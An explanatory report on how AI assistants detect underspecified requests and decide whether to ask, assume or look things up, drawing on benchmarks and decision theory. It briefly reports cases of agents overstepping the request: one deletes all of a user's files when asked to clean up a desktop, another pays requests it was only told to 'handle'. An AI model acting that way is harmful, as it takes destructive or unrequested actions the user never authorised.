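# How AI assistants use clarifying questions and feedback to narrow a task

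## What a clarification loop is

A clarification loop is the back-and-forth by which an AI assistant and its user settle what a request means. Suppose a user types "Summarise our sales figures for the board". The request doesn't specify the period (last quarter or the full year) or the form (one page or slides), so four different documents would satisfy it, though the user probably wants only one of them.

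The assistant might find nothing in the conversation or the sales records that settles the period, so it asks whether the user wants last quarter or the full year. The user answers "last quarter", which rules out two of the four possible documents. The form is still undecided, and this time the assistant guesses. It writes a single page and adds a line above it saying that it has assumed one page and can make slides instead. This is a stated assumption, a guess that the assistant announces while going ahead so that the user can correct it. The user reads the page, remembers that the finance director will be showing the figures on a screen, and asks for slides. The assistant rebuilds the summary as slides and keeps to last quarter, since the user corrected only the form. The user looks through the slides and accepts them.

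In every clarification loop, the assistant finds a gap in what it knows about the task, asks a question or makes an assumption, takes in the reply, and checks whether it now knows enough. The sales example went through this cycle twice, once with a question and once with an assumption. Whether it is better to ask or assume at a given gap is a separate problem. In many loops the assistant never asks a question; it writes a draft, and the user says what is wrong with it.

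### What counts as a gap

The scope of a task is what it includes, what it leaves out, and the conditions the result must meet. Exclusions are easy to forget, because people seldom list what they don't want. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user presumably wouldn't have thought to say that the files should be kept.

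A request is underspecified if several materially different results would satisfy it, given everything the assistant can see. The differences must be material because every request leaves trivial details open. The sales request, for example, doesn't specify a typeface, but the board is unlikely to care. Whether a request is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. If the assistant can see the calendar entry "Q3 board review, slides only", the same seven-word request leaves nothing important open.

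*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses this dependence on context to distinguish underspecification from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of language itself, as when a word or sentence has two meanings. "Board" is ambiguous because it can also mean a plank, but that causes no trouble here. The period is unclear because the request doesn't mention one, not because any word is ambiguous. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has a separate label, "missingness", for requests that omit a key requirement. Both ambiguity and missingness can leave a request underspecified.

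Whether a query is underspecified can also change during a conversation. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which deals with turning plain-language questions into database queries, defines a query as underspecified while the current state of the interaction still allows several plausible readings with different results. Once the user has said "last quarter", only the form of the sales summary is still unspecified.

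### Questions, confirmation requests and corrections

An assistant asks a clarifying question, such as "Last quarter or the full year?", to learn something about what the user wants. It makes a confirmation request, such as "I'll summarise last quarter on one page, all right?", to get the user's approval for an interpretation, plan or action it has already formed. A clarifying question identifies the missing detail for the user, while a confirmation request leaves the user to spot whatever is wrong with the proposal, and a busy user may say yes without looking hard.

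A correction comes from the user, after a draft or result has shown how the assistant interpreted the request. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the turns of real conversations by type and distinguishes several ways in which users respond to a misunderstanding. In a repair, the user directly corrects it ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), as the user in the sales example did by asking for slides. In a reformulation, the user rephrases the request. In a restart, the user abandons the session and begins a new one.

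These categories are hard to separate in practice. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) distinguishes clarification, which seeks a better understanding of the existing exchange, from a follow-up, which carries the exchange forward. When three of the researchers on the Shaikh study labelled conversations by hand, much of their early disagreement was over this distinction. *AM-Bench* counts any explicit request to the user for information or permission as clarification, but not an agent's checks on its own work, so it groups clarifying questions with confirmation requests. Rates of "clarification" from different studies often don't measure the same thing.

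### Why people leave things out

To some extent, users have to leave details out of their requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture in an image might have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves. Useful requests omit inessential details, and problems start when the user omits ones that matter. Which details matter depends on the purpose. In a picture of a family having breakfast, the wood of the table hardly matters, unless the picture is an advertisement in a furniture catalogue.

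People also leave out context they share with colleagues. If the board meets every quarter, a colleague knows which period the summary should cover, so the user is used to not mentioning it and doesn't mention it to an assistant either, though the assistant knows nothing about the board. Other details seem too obvious to state, such as wanting actual sales figures rather than forecasts. Sometimes the user hasn't decided yet. In the sales example, the user hadn't thought about the form until they had a page to look at.

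*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their first queries. The study collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who were using a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes long reports with citations. It compared the first and last versions of queries that the researchers rewrote after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a time period or a place (which the study calls "scope", a narrower use of the word), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format. In the sales request, the missing period falls under "scope", and the missing form is a preference.

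These numbers come from three people and only from conversations that needed a rewrite, so they are a rough guide to what people omit and little evidence of how often they omit it. The comparison also can't separate what a researcher had in mind from the start from what the researcher worked out after reading the answer.

Users fairly often seem to work out what they want during the conversation. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared people's prompts with the intention each person had specified. In 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the experimental group, more than half of the prompts didn't match that intention, and the shift mostly came after the first answer. An assistant that asked every conceivable question at the start would collect some answers that the user would later take back.

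### Enough understanding for the purpose

People also leave things out when they talk to each other, and *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) is an influential account of how they cope. Clark and Brennan start from the observation that saying something is not enough to communicate it. In a recorded conversation they quote, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She echoes "have a car?" and answers no only after he says yeah. His question wasn't communicated until he confirmed it. Clark and Brennan therefore split each contribution into a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the partner gives evidence of having understood it. Grounding is the joint process of reaching the point where both believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

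Evidence of understanding can be negative, like the puzzled echo, or positive. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence as well as signs of trouble, and that it comes as acknowledgments ("uh huh"), continued attention, or a fitting next turn. A typed chat has no nods or glances, so most of the evidence comes from the next turn, which may be an assistant's draft. The draft shows the user how the assistant interpreted the request, and it counts as evidence of understanding only if that interpretation is correct. One of their illustrations is a Marx Brothers joke in which Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him. He replies that he is very ticklish, and she tries again with "I mean, where do you live?" Her second attempt clarifies what she meant, as a user's correction does after a draft.

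The theory also explains why a terse request can be sensible. Clark and Brennan hold that partners try to minimise their joint effort, from the first utterance to its acceptance. Starting with a rough utterance and letting the partner help often takes less effort for both than having the speaker compose a perfect one, especially under time pressure or when the speaker doesn't know what the partner knows. On this view, the user who types seven words about sales figures expects a short request plus a question or two to take less effort than a full brief, which is true only if the assistant does its share of the work.

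People need more evidence that they have been understood when the stakes are higher. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man arranging to meet someone. If he really hates being stood up in public places, he will want strong evidence that the other person has understood him. Weizenbaum (1967) had made a similar argument about his early chatbot ELIZA in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, adding that absolute understanding is impossible for both humans and machines. A user who wants a quick private look at sales may be happy with any of the four documents, but one that goes to the directors is worth checking. The partners can also disagree about how much checking is enough. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches his five-year-old son a game and keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy thinks he has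 it, much like an assistant that keeps checking with a satisfied user.

### Librarians, forms and search boxes

Librarians developed a deliberate version of this process, the reference interview, in which they question a reader at the desk to find out what the reader is really after. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, taped interviews with librarians and information specialists about how they did it. He distinguished four levels of need:

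- the visceral need, which may be only a vague dissatisfaction;
- the conscious need, a rambling description in the person's head;
- the formalized need, a clear statement of the question;
- the compromised need, the question as the person recasts it to suit what the library's files can deliver.

Readers usually start with the compromised need, and the librarian's skill lies in working back from it. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into research for a company proposal on commercial aviation. A question about whether a certain place existed turned into a search on rat repellents. Most of the librarians thought it critical to learn why the person wanted the information, and Taylor observed that people who cannot define what they want can often discuss why they need it. Sometimes the librarian stopped to run a brief search and came back with "Is this what you mean?", which amounts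 to showing a draft. These findings come from librarians' descriptions of their own work, and Taylor noted that no quantitative data existed.

Early dialogue systems worked through a fixed list of questions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the design to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. The designer writes a frame, which is a list of slots such as departure city and date, with a question for each. A frame for the sales summary would have a slot for the period and a slot for the form. The simplest systems ask until all the slots are full, query a database, and report back. They can't ask about anything the designer didn't foresee. The design dominated the industry for over 30 years and reached phones around 2010 with assistants such as Apple's Siri. More elaborate versions could also confirm what they had understood, either outright or in passing.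 Corrections were a weak point because frustrated users tend to exaggerate their speech ("I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston"), which is harder for software to recognise than ordinary talk.

Search engines left most of the clarifying to the user, who retyped the query. When a search system did ask a clarifying question, it could use a fixed template. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) gives "Did you mean A or B?" as an example.

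### When an answer is always possible

A form-filling system had to ask for a missing departure city because it couldn't query its database without one. A language model can respond to the sales request immediately with a plausible summary, choosing the period and format itself. It also accepts nearly any kind of request, so designers can't list the slots in advance, and the model has to work out what is missing. As alternatives to asking, Tanjim and colleagues list rewriting the request into a clearer one and answering every plausible reading in one long reply. The balance of effort that Clark and Brennan described has also changed, because a model can write in seconds a draft that might take a colleague an afternoon, while the user still has to read it.

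Earlier chat models mostly went ahead without asking. Shaikh and colleagues studied logs from two services running OpenAI models and found that the assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. Users spent 18% of their own turns on repairs. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also clarified in 2% of their turns, but they over-responded in only 5% and asked far more follow-up questions relative to their users than the models did. Their users needed repairs in only 3% of turns. The comparison is loose because the tasks in the data sets differed.

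Newer agents still seem to have some of this habit. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave the results to three deep research agents, one of them running on GPT-5.4. The agents struggled to recognise that something was missing. Even when they did, they often went ahead without asking and filled the gap from what they had learned in training. Their reports answered the original question less well, but in the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. This kind of failure is hard to spot from the document alone. For example, a full-year summary can have every figure right but be no use to a board that is meeting about last quarter.

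## Noticing that a request leaves something out

Before an assistant can ask about a missing detail, it has to notice that the detail is missing. A language model can go ahead without the detail, so the assistant needs a way to look for gaps, and knowing what kinds there are helps.

### What can be unclear

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle unclear requests, sorts the sources of trouble into five kinds. It uses "ambiguity" for all five, so the term covers missing details as well as double meanings. The first four kinds concern the request, and the fifth concerns the user's later replies.

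| Kind | What is unclear | Example | What the assistant could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | The meaning of a word or the structure of a sentence | "Please tell me about the seal." | The animal or the official stamp? |
| Intent | The goal, the extent of the task, or which of two conflicting goals matters more | "Help me write a report." | For work, for a course or for yourself? |
| Contextual | Which person, thing, place or time | "Tell me how to reach London." | Where are you starting from? |
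| Epistemic | Knowledge the user assumes is shared, names the model doesn't know, or the standard behind a word like "good" | "Recommend a good movie." | Which genre, and do reviews matter to you? |
| Interactional | A reply that is vague, contradictory, wrong or off the point | "It's urgent. No rush actually." | Should I treat this as a priority? |

In the sales request, the missing period is a contextual gap and the missing form is a gap in intent.

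Other researchers classify such requests differently. Tanjim and colleagues compared four classification schemes and found that two of them put the same question in different categories. The question asks for the "real name" of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film, which could mean the actress's name or the character's full name. One scheme classed it as a missing detail and the other as a clash between literal and implied meaning. For an assistant, the label matters less than the missing detail, since it would ask "the actress or the character?" either way.

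### A gap in the request or a gap in knowledge

An assistant can be unsure of its answer because it doesn't know what the user wants or because it doesn't know the facts. If it can't tell which quarter the board is meeting about, it should ask the user, even if the answer turns out to be in the user's calendar. If it doesn't know what the company sold in that quarter, it should usually open the sales records.

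Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. They often class uncertainty from an unclear request as aleatoric, a term for randomness in the outcome that more factual knowledge wouldn't remove. (The table's "epistemic" row uses the term more broadly, since what counts as a good film depends on the user's taste.) Zhang and Choi (2023) argue in *Clarify When Necessary* that a clarifying question is most useful when the request is unclear and the model has enough knowledge to respond well once the user answers.

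*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) adds a third case, in which a question has several equally good answers. If a user asks for the name of one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model may be unsure which to name, but it has no need to ask anything. A detector that measures only the model's uncertainty can't show whether the model should look something up, ask the user or simply answer.

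### Asking the model whether something is missing

The simplest detection method is to ask the model. Zhang and Choi added the question "Is a follow-up question needed here?" after each request and used the model's probability of answering "No" as a score. They then measured how often this method ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't, where 0.5 is chance. Across three tasks and three models of the GPT-3 and Llama 2 generation, the results ranged from 0.37 to 0.55.

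*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which used about 12,000 test items, also found that the models of the time were of little practical use for spotting ambiguous queries. Telling them to reason step by step or showing them worked examples improved detection only slightly and could make them overconfident. Purpose-built classifiers hadn't done well either. Tanjim and colleagues cite one from 2021 that scored 23.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

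These are old models, and newer ones do much better when a prompt explicitly offers them the choice between asking and answering.

### Comparing several readings

Another approach uses the randomness in how models write. Given the same prompt several times, a model may produce different answers, and a wide spread suggests that something is uncertain. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this kind, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. But answers can also vary because the model is guessing at a fact. Zhang and Choi therefore proposed Intent-Sim, which samples what the user might say instead of what the assistant might answer:

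1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French and asks what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated replies, 60% mean the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropy would be 0 if every reply agreed and 1 bit if the replies split evenly between the two meanings. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. The replies split 80 to 20, so the entropy is lower, at 0.72 bits.

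Intent-Sim did best in four of the six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Choi tried, but its lead was modest. When they used it to pick 10% of the requests for clarification, they got between 6% and 24% of the improvement that clarifying every request would have brought. Picking at random would get about 10%. On the ranking measure, Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Luo and colleagues later tried it on two small, newer models. It lowered one model's accuracy in deciding whether to ask or answer from 71% to 62%, and raised the other's from 58% to 60%.

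All sampling methods can miss an ambiguity because the model may pick the same reading every time. If an assistant drafts the sales summary ten times and covers the full year in all ten, the entropy is zero, even though the user may have wanted last quarter.

*Why Don't You Know?* tested how serious this is, using 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had a question with one answer, one with several good answers, and one that no one could answer without more information. For instance, the question of which club first won the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup has one answer, Juventus, but a question about "those tournaments" has no definite answer. Human annotators checked that no reading of the unclear questions was much more likely than the others.

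The study applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. When a question had N equally good answers, a model that had learned them all might give each a probability of 1/N. A measure based on the probability of the answer would then give an uncertainty of log N, as if the model hadn't learned them. On unclear questions, by contrast, the models tended to settle on one reading and repeat it, so they looked more certain than on questions they had simply got wrong.

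The study scored each measure by how well it singled out bad answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on clear single-answer questions and 0.44 when unclear ones were mixed in. Asking GPT-4.1 to state its own confidence scored 0.86 on the clear questions and 0.31 on the mixture. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same kind of decline, so the problem remains in newer models.

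Unclear requests sometimes produce varied answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an error predictor, trained on semantic entropy, that put the chance of error on one ambiguous question at 73.8% because the model's answers varied. Error prediction improved on both clear and ambiguous questions when the method first estimated whether a question was ambiguous and then used that estimate to interpret the variation.

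An assistant also has to find where the gap is, or it can only ask a general question such as "What do you mean?" In *CLARITY*, Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026) found that systems for turning plain-language questions into database queries often detected ambiguity but struggled to locate its source. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) traces uncertainty to parts of the request, using a technique from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Ambiguous requests tended to get higher scores than clear ones, including on GPT-5.4-mini, but the size of the difference varied by model.

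### Checking the fields of a tool call

Assistants often operate software through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields. Suppose the tool that builds the sales summary requires a period and a format. A program can check that both fields have values before it runs the command, much as the form-filling systems of the 1970s checked their slots. This check takes little computation and identifies exactly which field is missing.

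But a language model rarely has to leave a field empty, because it can fill in "full year" without any basis. It is more useful to check where each value came from. She and colleagues built a safeguard that checks each value in a tool call, before the call runs, for evidence in the user's request or the results of earlier steps. If any value lacks evidence, the safeguard can block the call and ask the user.

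Some gaps in a request don't correspond to any field. In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays them. It could also have rejected them or just told the user about them. The safeguard therefore has a separate step that checks whether the context supports only one reading of the request.

She and colleagues compared the safeguard with a model that judged only whether each action was acceptable. Across 11 models, the average error rate on actions that departed from the user's intent fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one test set and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. These figures also include cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, so they don't separately measure how well the method finds missing values.

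### Unclear in words, clear in context

A detector can also be too sensitive. Zhang and Choi give the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does. An assistant that asked about every double meaning would ask which Boston the user meant.

Their results give a rough idea of how often the obvious reading is right. They took ambiguous questions from a dataset with human-written answers and had GPT-3 answer without clarification. It was right 52% of the time when they treated the original human-written answer as the one the user wanted, but only 23% of the time when they weighted every reading equally. Choosing the most likely reading is therefore much better than guessing at random, though GPT-3 still got about half of the questions wrong.

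An assistant can answer some ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. In a sample that Zhang and Choi analysed, 44% of the ambiguities in the question-answering data came from questions with several correct answers. If a user asks when West Germany won the World Cup, for example, the assistant can list the years.

The probability of each reading depends on the person, the place and the time, and Zhang and Choi consider the true distribution impossible to collect. A detector given only the sentence will therefore raise some false alarms.

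### How often models answer too early

*ClarifyMT-Bench* measures what models do with unclear requests over several turns. Luo and colleagues collected 1,020 requests, most of them written by language models and all checked by people. They continued each one with six types of simulated user, a language model playing the user's part, which made 6,120 dialogues. When the assistant asks for the details of a three-day trip, the six types respond like this:

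- **Precise:** gives a city, dates and a budget.
- **Partial-vague:** says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring."
- **Off-focus:** asks whether Japan is safe.
- **Contradictory:** wants a cheap trip, then a fancy one.
- **Factually wrong:** wants to stay near the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto.
- **Refusal:** tells the assistant to just make the plan.

The test prompt instructed ten models to begin each reply with either an answer or a clarifying question. The benchmark labeled every opening request as needing a question, so any direct answer counted as too early. The models answered too early 23% of the time on average, from 11% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 47% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

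Most models nearly always asked a clarifying question when the goal was vague, as in "Help me write a report". But when only the scope was open, as in "Tell me about quantum computing", Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 27% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 17%. The benchmark counts not asking as a mistake, which seems harsh here, since many people who type that request would be happy with an overview.

Under the benchmark, once the user has replied, the assistant should answer the precise and refusing users and ask the other four another question. The models made mistakes in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63% of precise replies, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so after 85% of refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B answered nearly all the precise users but asked again after only 37% of vague replies. Average accuracy ranged from 58% to 77%. An assistant that always asked again would have scored 67%, so most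 of these models weren't much better than a fixed rule at telling when to answer and when to ask again.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too few clarifying questions and that this gets worse as a conversation goes on. The second claim looks doubtful. A second turn seems to have counted as correct only if the first one was too, so scores would fall even if a model decided equally well throughout. For all ten models, the published second-turn score is almost exactly the first-turn score multiplied by the accuracy after the user's reply. For OpenAI's o3, for example, 71.8% times 64.2% gives the published 46.1%. Three of the ten models also scored higher on the third turn than on the second.

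### Splitting the decision into stages

Luo and colleagues built ClarifyAgent to improve these decisions. It divides the work into four stages, each handled by a separate call to the same model, and a fifth call writes the reply.

1. The perceiver extracts what the user has said and looks for contradictions.
2. The forecaster guesses which of the six types the user belongs to.
3. The tracker marks each needed detail as filled, unfilled or in conflict.
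4. The planner uses all of this to choose between asking and answering.

If the user replies "Somewhere in Japan in early spring", the tracker should still mark the city and dates as unfilled, and the planner should ask about them. If the user says "Just make the plan", the same details are missing, but the forecaster's guess gives the planner a reason to go ahead.

On the turn after the user's reply, ClarifyAgent raised average accuracy from 71% to 88% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 88% with Qwen-2.5-7B. With Llama, correct decisions after a refusal rose from 44% to 82%. But Qwen's accuracy with precise users fell from 97% to 85%.

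This test unfairly favors the forecaster, which sorts users into the same six types that Luo and colleagues used to create the dialogues. The type largely determines the correct action, and real users don't fall into six types. Still, Qwen reached 82% without the forecaster, so most of its improvement came from the other stages. Luo and colleagues tried the method only on these two small models, so it is unclear how much a stronger model would gain.

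### How often assistants ask without a prompt to do so

Most users don't tell an assistant to choose between asking and answering. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested what assistants do by default, as part of a wider study of whether they leave people in control. It used 500 simulated messages that each omit something crucial. In one, a traveller gives a budget and trip length and asks where to find authentic local food, but doesn't name the city.

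Another model, o3, graded each response. It started from ten points and deducted:

- ten if the assistant asked nothing;
- four if its questions missed the most important gap;
- three if they were hard to understand;
- two if it didn't explain why it needed the information.

The average score, converted to a percentage, is only a lower bound on the share of messages on which the assistant asked a question, because a response without a question scores zero.

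The 25 models in the main test, released up to August 2025, averaged 24%, and twelve scored below 10%. The newest did far better. GPT-5 scored 81% with extended reasoning and 78% without it, Grok-4 scored 78%, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62%. Release date doesn't fully explain the scores, since a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 67% and Gemini-2.5-Pro, from the following spring, scored only 11%.

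Sturgeon and colleagues also ran a smaller test on nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared an instruction to support the user's autonomy with one to be direct and avoid follow-up questions. Every model scored 5 to 22 points higher on clarification under the first instruction. The published overall scores for these models combine six kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure how often the models ask by default.

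Differences in instructions may explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 78% of the opening requests in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, where the prompt gave it that option, and scored 35% in *HumanAgencyBench*, where no instruction did. In *Why Don't You Know?*, where the prompt required a one-sentence answer and nothing else, it didn't ask for clarification on any of the 539 unclear questions. The benchmarks also used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but a model that goes ahead without asking may well be able to notice that information is missing.

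## Deciding whether to ask, assume or look it up

An assistant that notices a request is missing information can ask the user, look for the answer elsewhere, or guess and say so. A question takes the user's time and attention, a search may take time and find nothing, and after a bad guess someone may have to redo the work. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to compare these options.

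### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if the assistant gets an answer before it acts. The assistant should ask when this value is greater than the cost of asking. In a simplified version of the formula that Pranav M R and colleagues use, the value of a question is

Σₐ P(a) × max E[U(y) | a] − max E[U(y)]

- U(y) is how useful a result y would be to the user.
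- E[U(y)] is the expected usefulness of y, averaged over everything the user might want and weighted by how likely each possibility is.
- "max" means that the assistant picks the result with the highest expected usefulness. The last term is therefore the best it can expect to do now, without asking.
- E[U(y) | a] is the same average after the user has given the answer a.
- P(a) is the probability of that answer. The assistant doesn't know which answer it will get, so the formula adds up the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

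A question isn't useful if every answer leads to the same result. The assistant may not know whether the board has eight members or nine, but the summary will be the same either way. Information gain, which measures the uncertainty removed in bits, would still be above zero for this question. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this distinction between reducing uncertainty and changing the result. An agent makes a plan from incomplete records while someone else holds the missing facts, and a solver calculates exactly how much each fact could change the best plan. The benchmark includes control cases in which the missing fact leaves the plan unchanged.

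The calculation of whether a question is worth asking is much older than language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to decision theory from the 1960s. Horvitz (1999) argued for applying it to software that works alongside a user. His principles, as Pranav M R and colleagues quote them, cover "uncertainty about a user's goals" and the use of "dialog to resolve key uncertainties", with attention to the drawbacks of that dialog. The word "key" matters because many uncertainties aren't worth asking about.

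The rule also defines two common complaints. An assistant under-asks if it goes ahead when a question would have been worth the time and effort, and over-asks if it asks questions that aren't.

### The sales example in minutes

Suppose the assistant gives the four possible sales summaries these probabilities (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| | One page | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 0.4 | 0.1 |
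| Full year | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A wrong version costs the user 10 minutes, and a question costs 3, including the interruption.

If the assistant asks nothing, its best guess is right with probability 0.4. A wrong guess loses 10 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes. If it spends 3 minutes asking about the period and the user says "last quarter", the probability that the user wants one page rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Guessing one page then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, or 5 minutes including the question. If the user says "full year", the assistant guesses slides, and the expected total is also 5 minutes. Asking about both the period and the form takes 6 minutes and leaves nothing to guess.

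The assistant should therefore ask one question, about the period. That question saves an average of 6 − 2 = 4 minutes and takes 3 to ask. Asking about the form as well would save only 2 minutes, because knowing the period makes the form easier to guess. The assistant at the start of this report asked only about the period and wrongly guessed that the form was one page. With these probabilities, a guess about the form would be wrong one time in five.

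The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the assistant writes its assumptions at the top of the page, the user may spot a wrong one immediately and lose only 4 minutes, rather than the hour they might lose if they discovered it in a board meeting.

| Cost of a wrong version | No question | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | **2.4** | 3.8 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | **5** | 6 |
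| 60 minutes | 36 | 15 | **6** |

With these probabilities, it is best to ask nothing if a mistake wastes less than 7.5 minutes, to ask once if it wastes 7.5 to 15 minutes, and to ask about both details if it wastes more.

Judging questions one at a time can go wrong. Suppose all four versions are equally likely and a mistake again wastes 10 minutes. The average time lost is 7.5 minutes with no questions, 8 with one and 6 with two. An assistant that considers only the next question would not ask it, so it would never get to the second. Pranav M R and colleagues make the general point that a question can be worth asking because of the questions it makes useful later.

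The rule also depends on the assistant's probabilities being about right. If the assistant were 90% sure of full-year slides, it would expect a loss of only 1 minute and wouldn't ask, even if the true probability were 40%. This is a realistic worry because models tend to settle on one reading of an unclear request and repeat it.

### Looking it up first

The calendar might show which period the board is discussing. Suppose checking it makes the user wait half a minute and has a 50% chance of settling the period. If it does, the assistant guesses the form, which takes an expected 2 minutes of the user's time. If it doesn't, the assistant asks about the period, which takes an expected 5 minutes, as before. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 minutes, so checking first is better than asking straight away. Checking is worthwhile here if it has more than a one-in-six chance of avoiding the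 3-minute question.

An assistant first has to work out whether it can look up the missing detail. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes splitting an agent's uncertainty about its next action into a part that comes from the user and a part that comes from the world. Depending on the split, the agent acts, asks the user, or checks something with its tools.

The mathematical model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) adds the option of doing other work in the meantime. Its agent can search the records, send a question to a person who is only sometimes available, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less promising, so an agent with nothing else to do should eventually stop searching and ask.

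Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner than an agent with none, because it can work while it waits for the reply, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one of their settings, the person is available half of the time and a search carries a small penalty compared with a question. If the records have between a 42% and a 52.5% chance of containing the answer, an agent with no other work should search first, but an agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. In their example, an agent buying supplies for a manager should ask about the acceptable delivery time if it still has delivered costs to compute, and compute them while it waits.

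The result assumes that a single search can show whether the answer is in the records and that the person's answers are always correct. In practice, though, the sales assistant can ask about the period and start on last quarter's figures without waiting for a reply, since a full-year summary would need them too.

### Letting the model estimate the numbers

Real users don't supply probabilities. Dong and colleagues get them from the language model itself:

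1. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want.
2. It writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts the user's likely answers and estimates how each would change the probabilities.
4. The method calculates the value of each question minus its cost. It asks the best one if the difference is positive, and otherwise acts.

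The cycle repeats after every answer. Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing the flight a user would prefer, and buying a product after the researchers removed details from the request. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

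With GPT-4.1, the method often needed fewer questions for the same result. It chose flights as well after an average of 1.5 questions as it did when it always asked four. In diagnosis, it was right 78% of the time after about eight questions, the same accuracy as when it always asked ten. Stopping at 90% confidence reduced the number of questions to about 6.5, but only 65% of those diagnoses were correct.

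A confidence threshold ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correct animal, and deducted the same amount for each question in both tasks. In their two illustrative games, the threshold method stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong diagnosis, but asked nine extra questions about an animal it had already guessed correctly. The value-of-information method asked more questions about the diagnosis and fewer about the animal.

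On average, GPT-4.1 asked more questions with the new method than with the 90% threshold in both games, even the low-stakes animal game. Gemini asked fewer in both. Its questions fell from 11.3 to 4.2 per animal game and from 9.3 to 7.0 per diagnosis, so it cut back more where the stakes were lower. But it also guessed only 15% of the animals correctly, compared with 36% under the threshold.

In a test with Gemini on the animal and medical games, the method beat the best alternative at the three lowest per-question penalties and lost to it at the two highest. At the highest penalty, the method scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so Gemini was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

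Dong and colleagues also had to decide for themselves how heavily to penalize asking a question. They gave every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. Measuring how much a question burdens a user is a separate and harder problem.

### Questions about the fields of a tool call

Deciding whether to ask is easier when the assistant is filling in a tool call, because the fields limit what can be missing. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. If the user wants to text Maya, who has both a home and a work number, the assistant has reason to ask which one to use.

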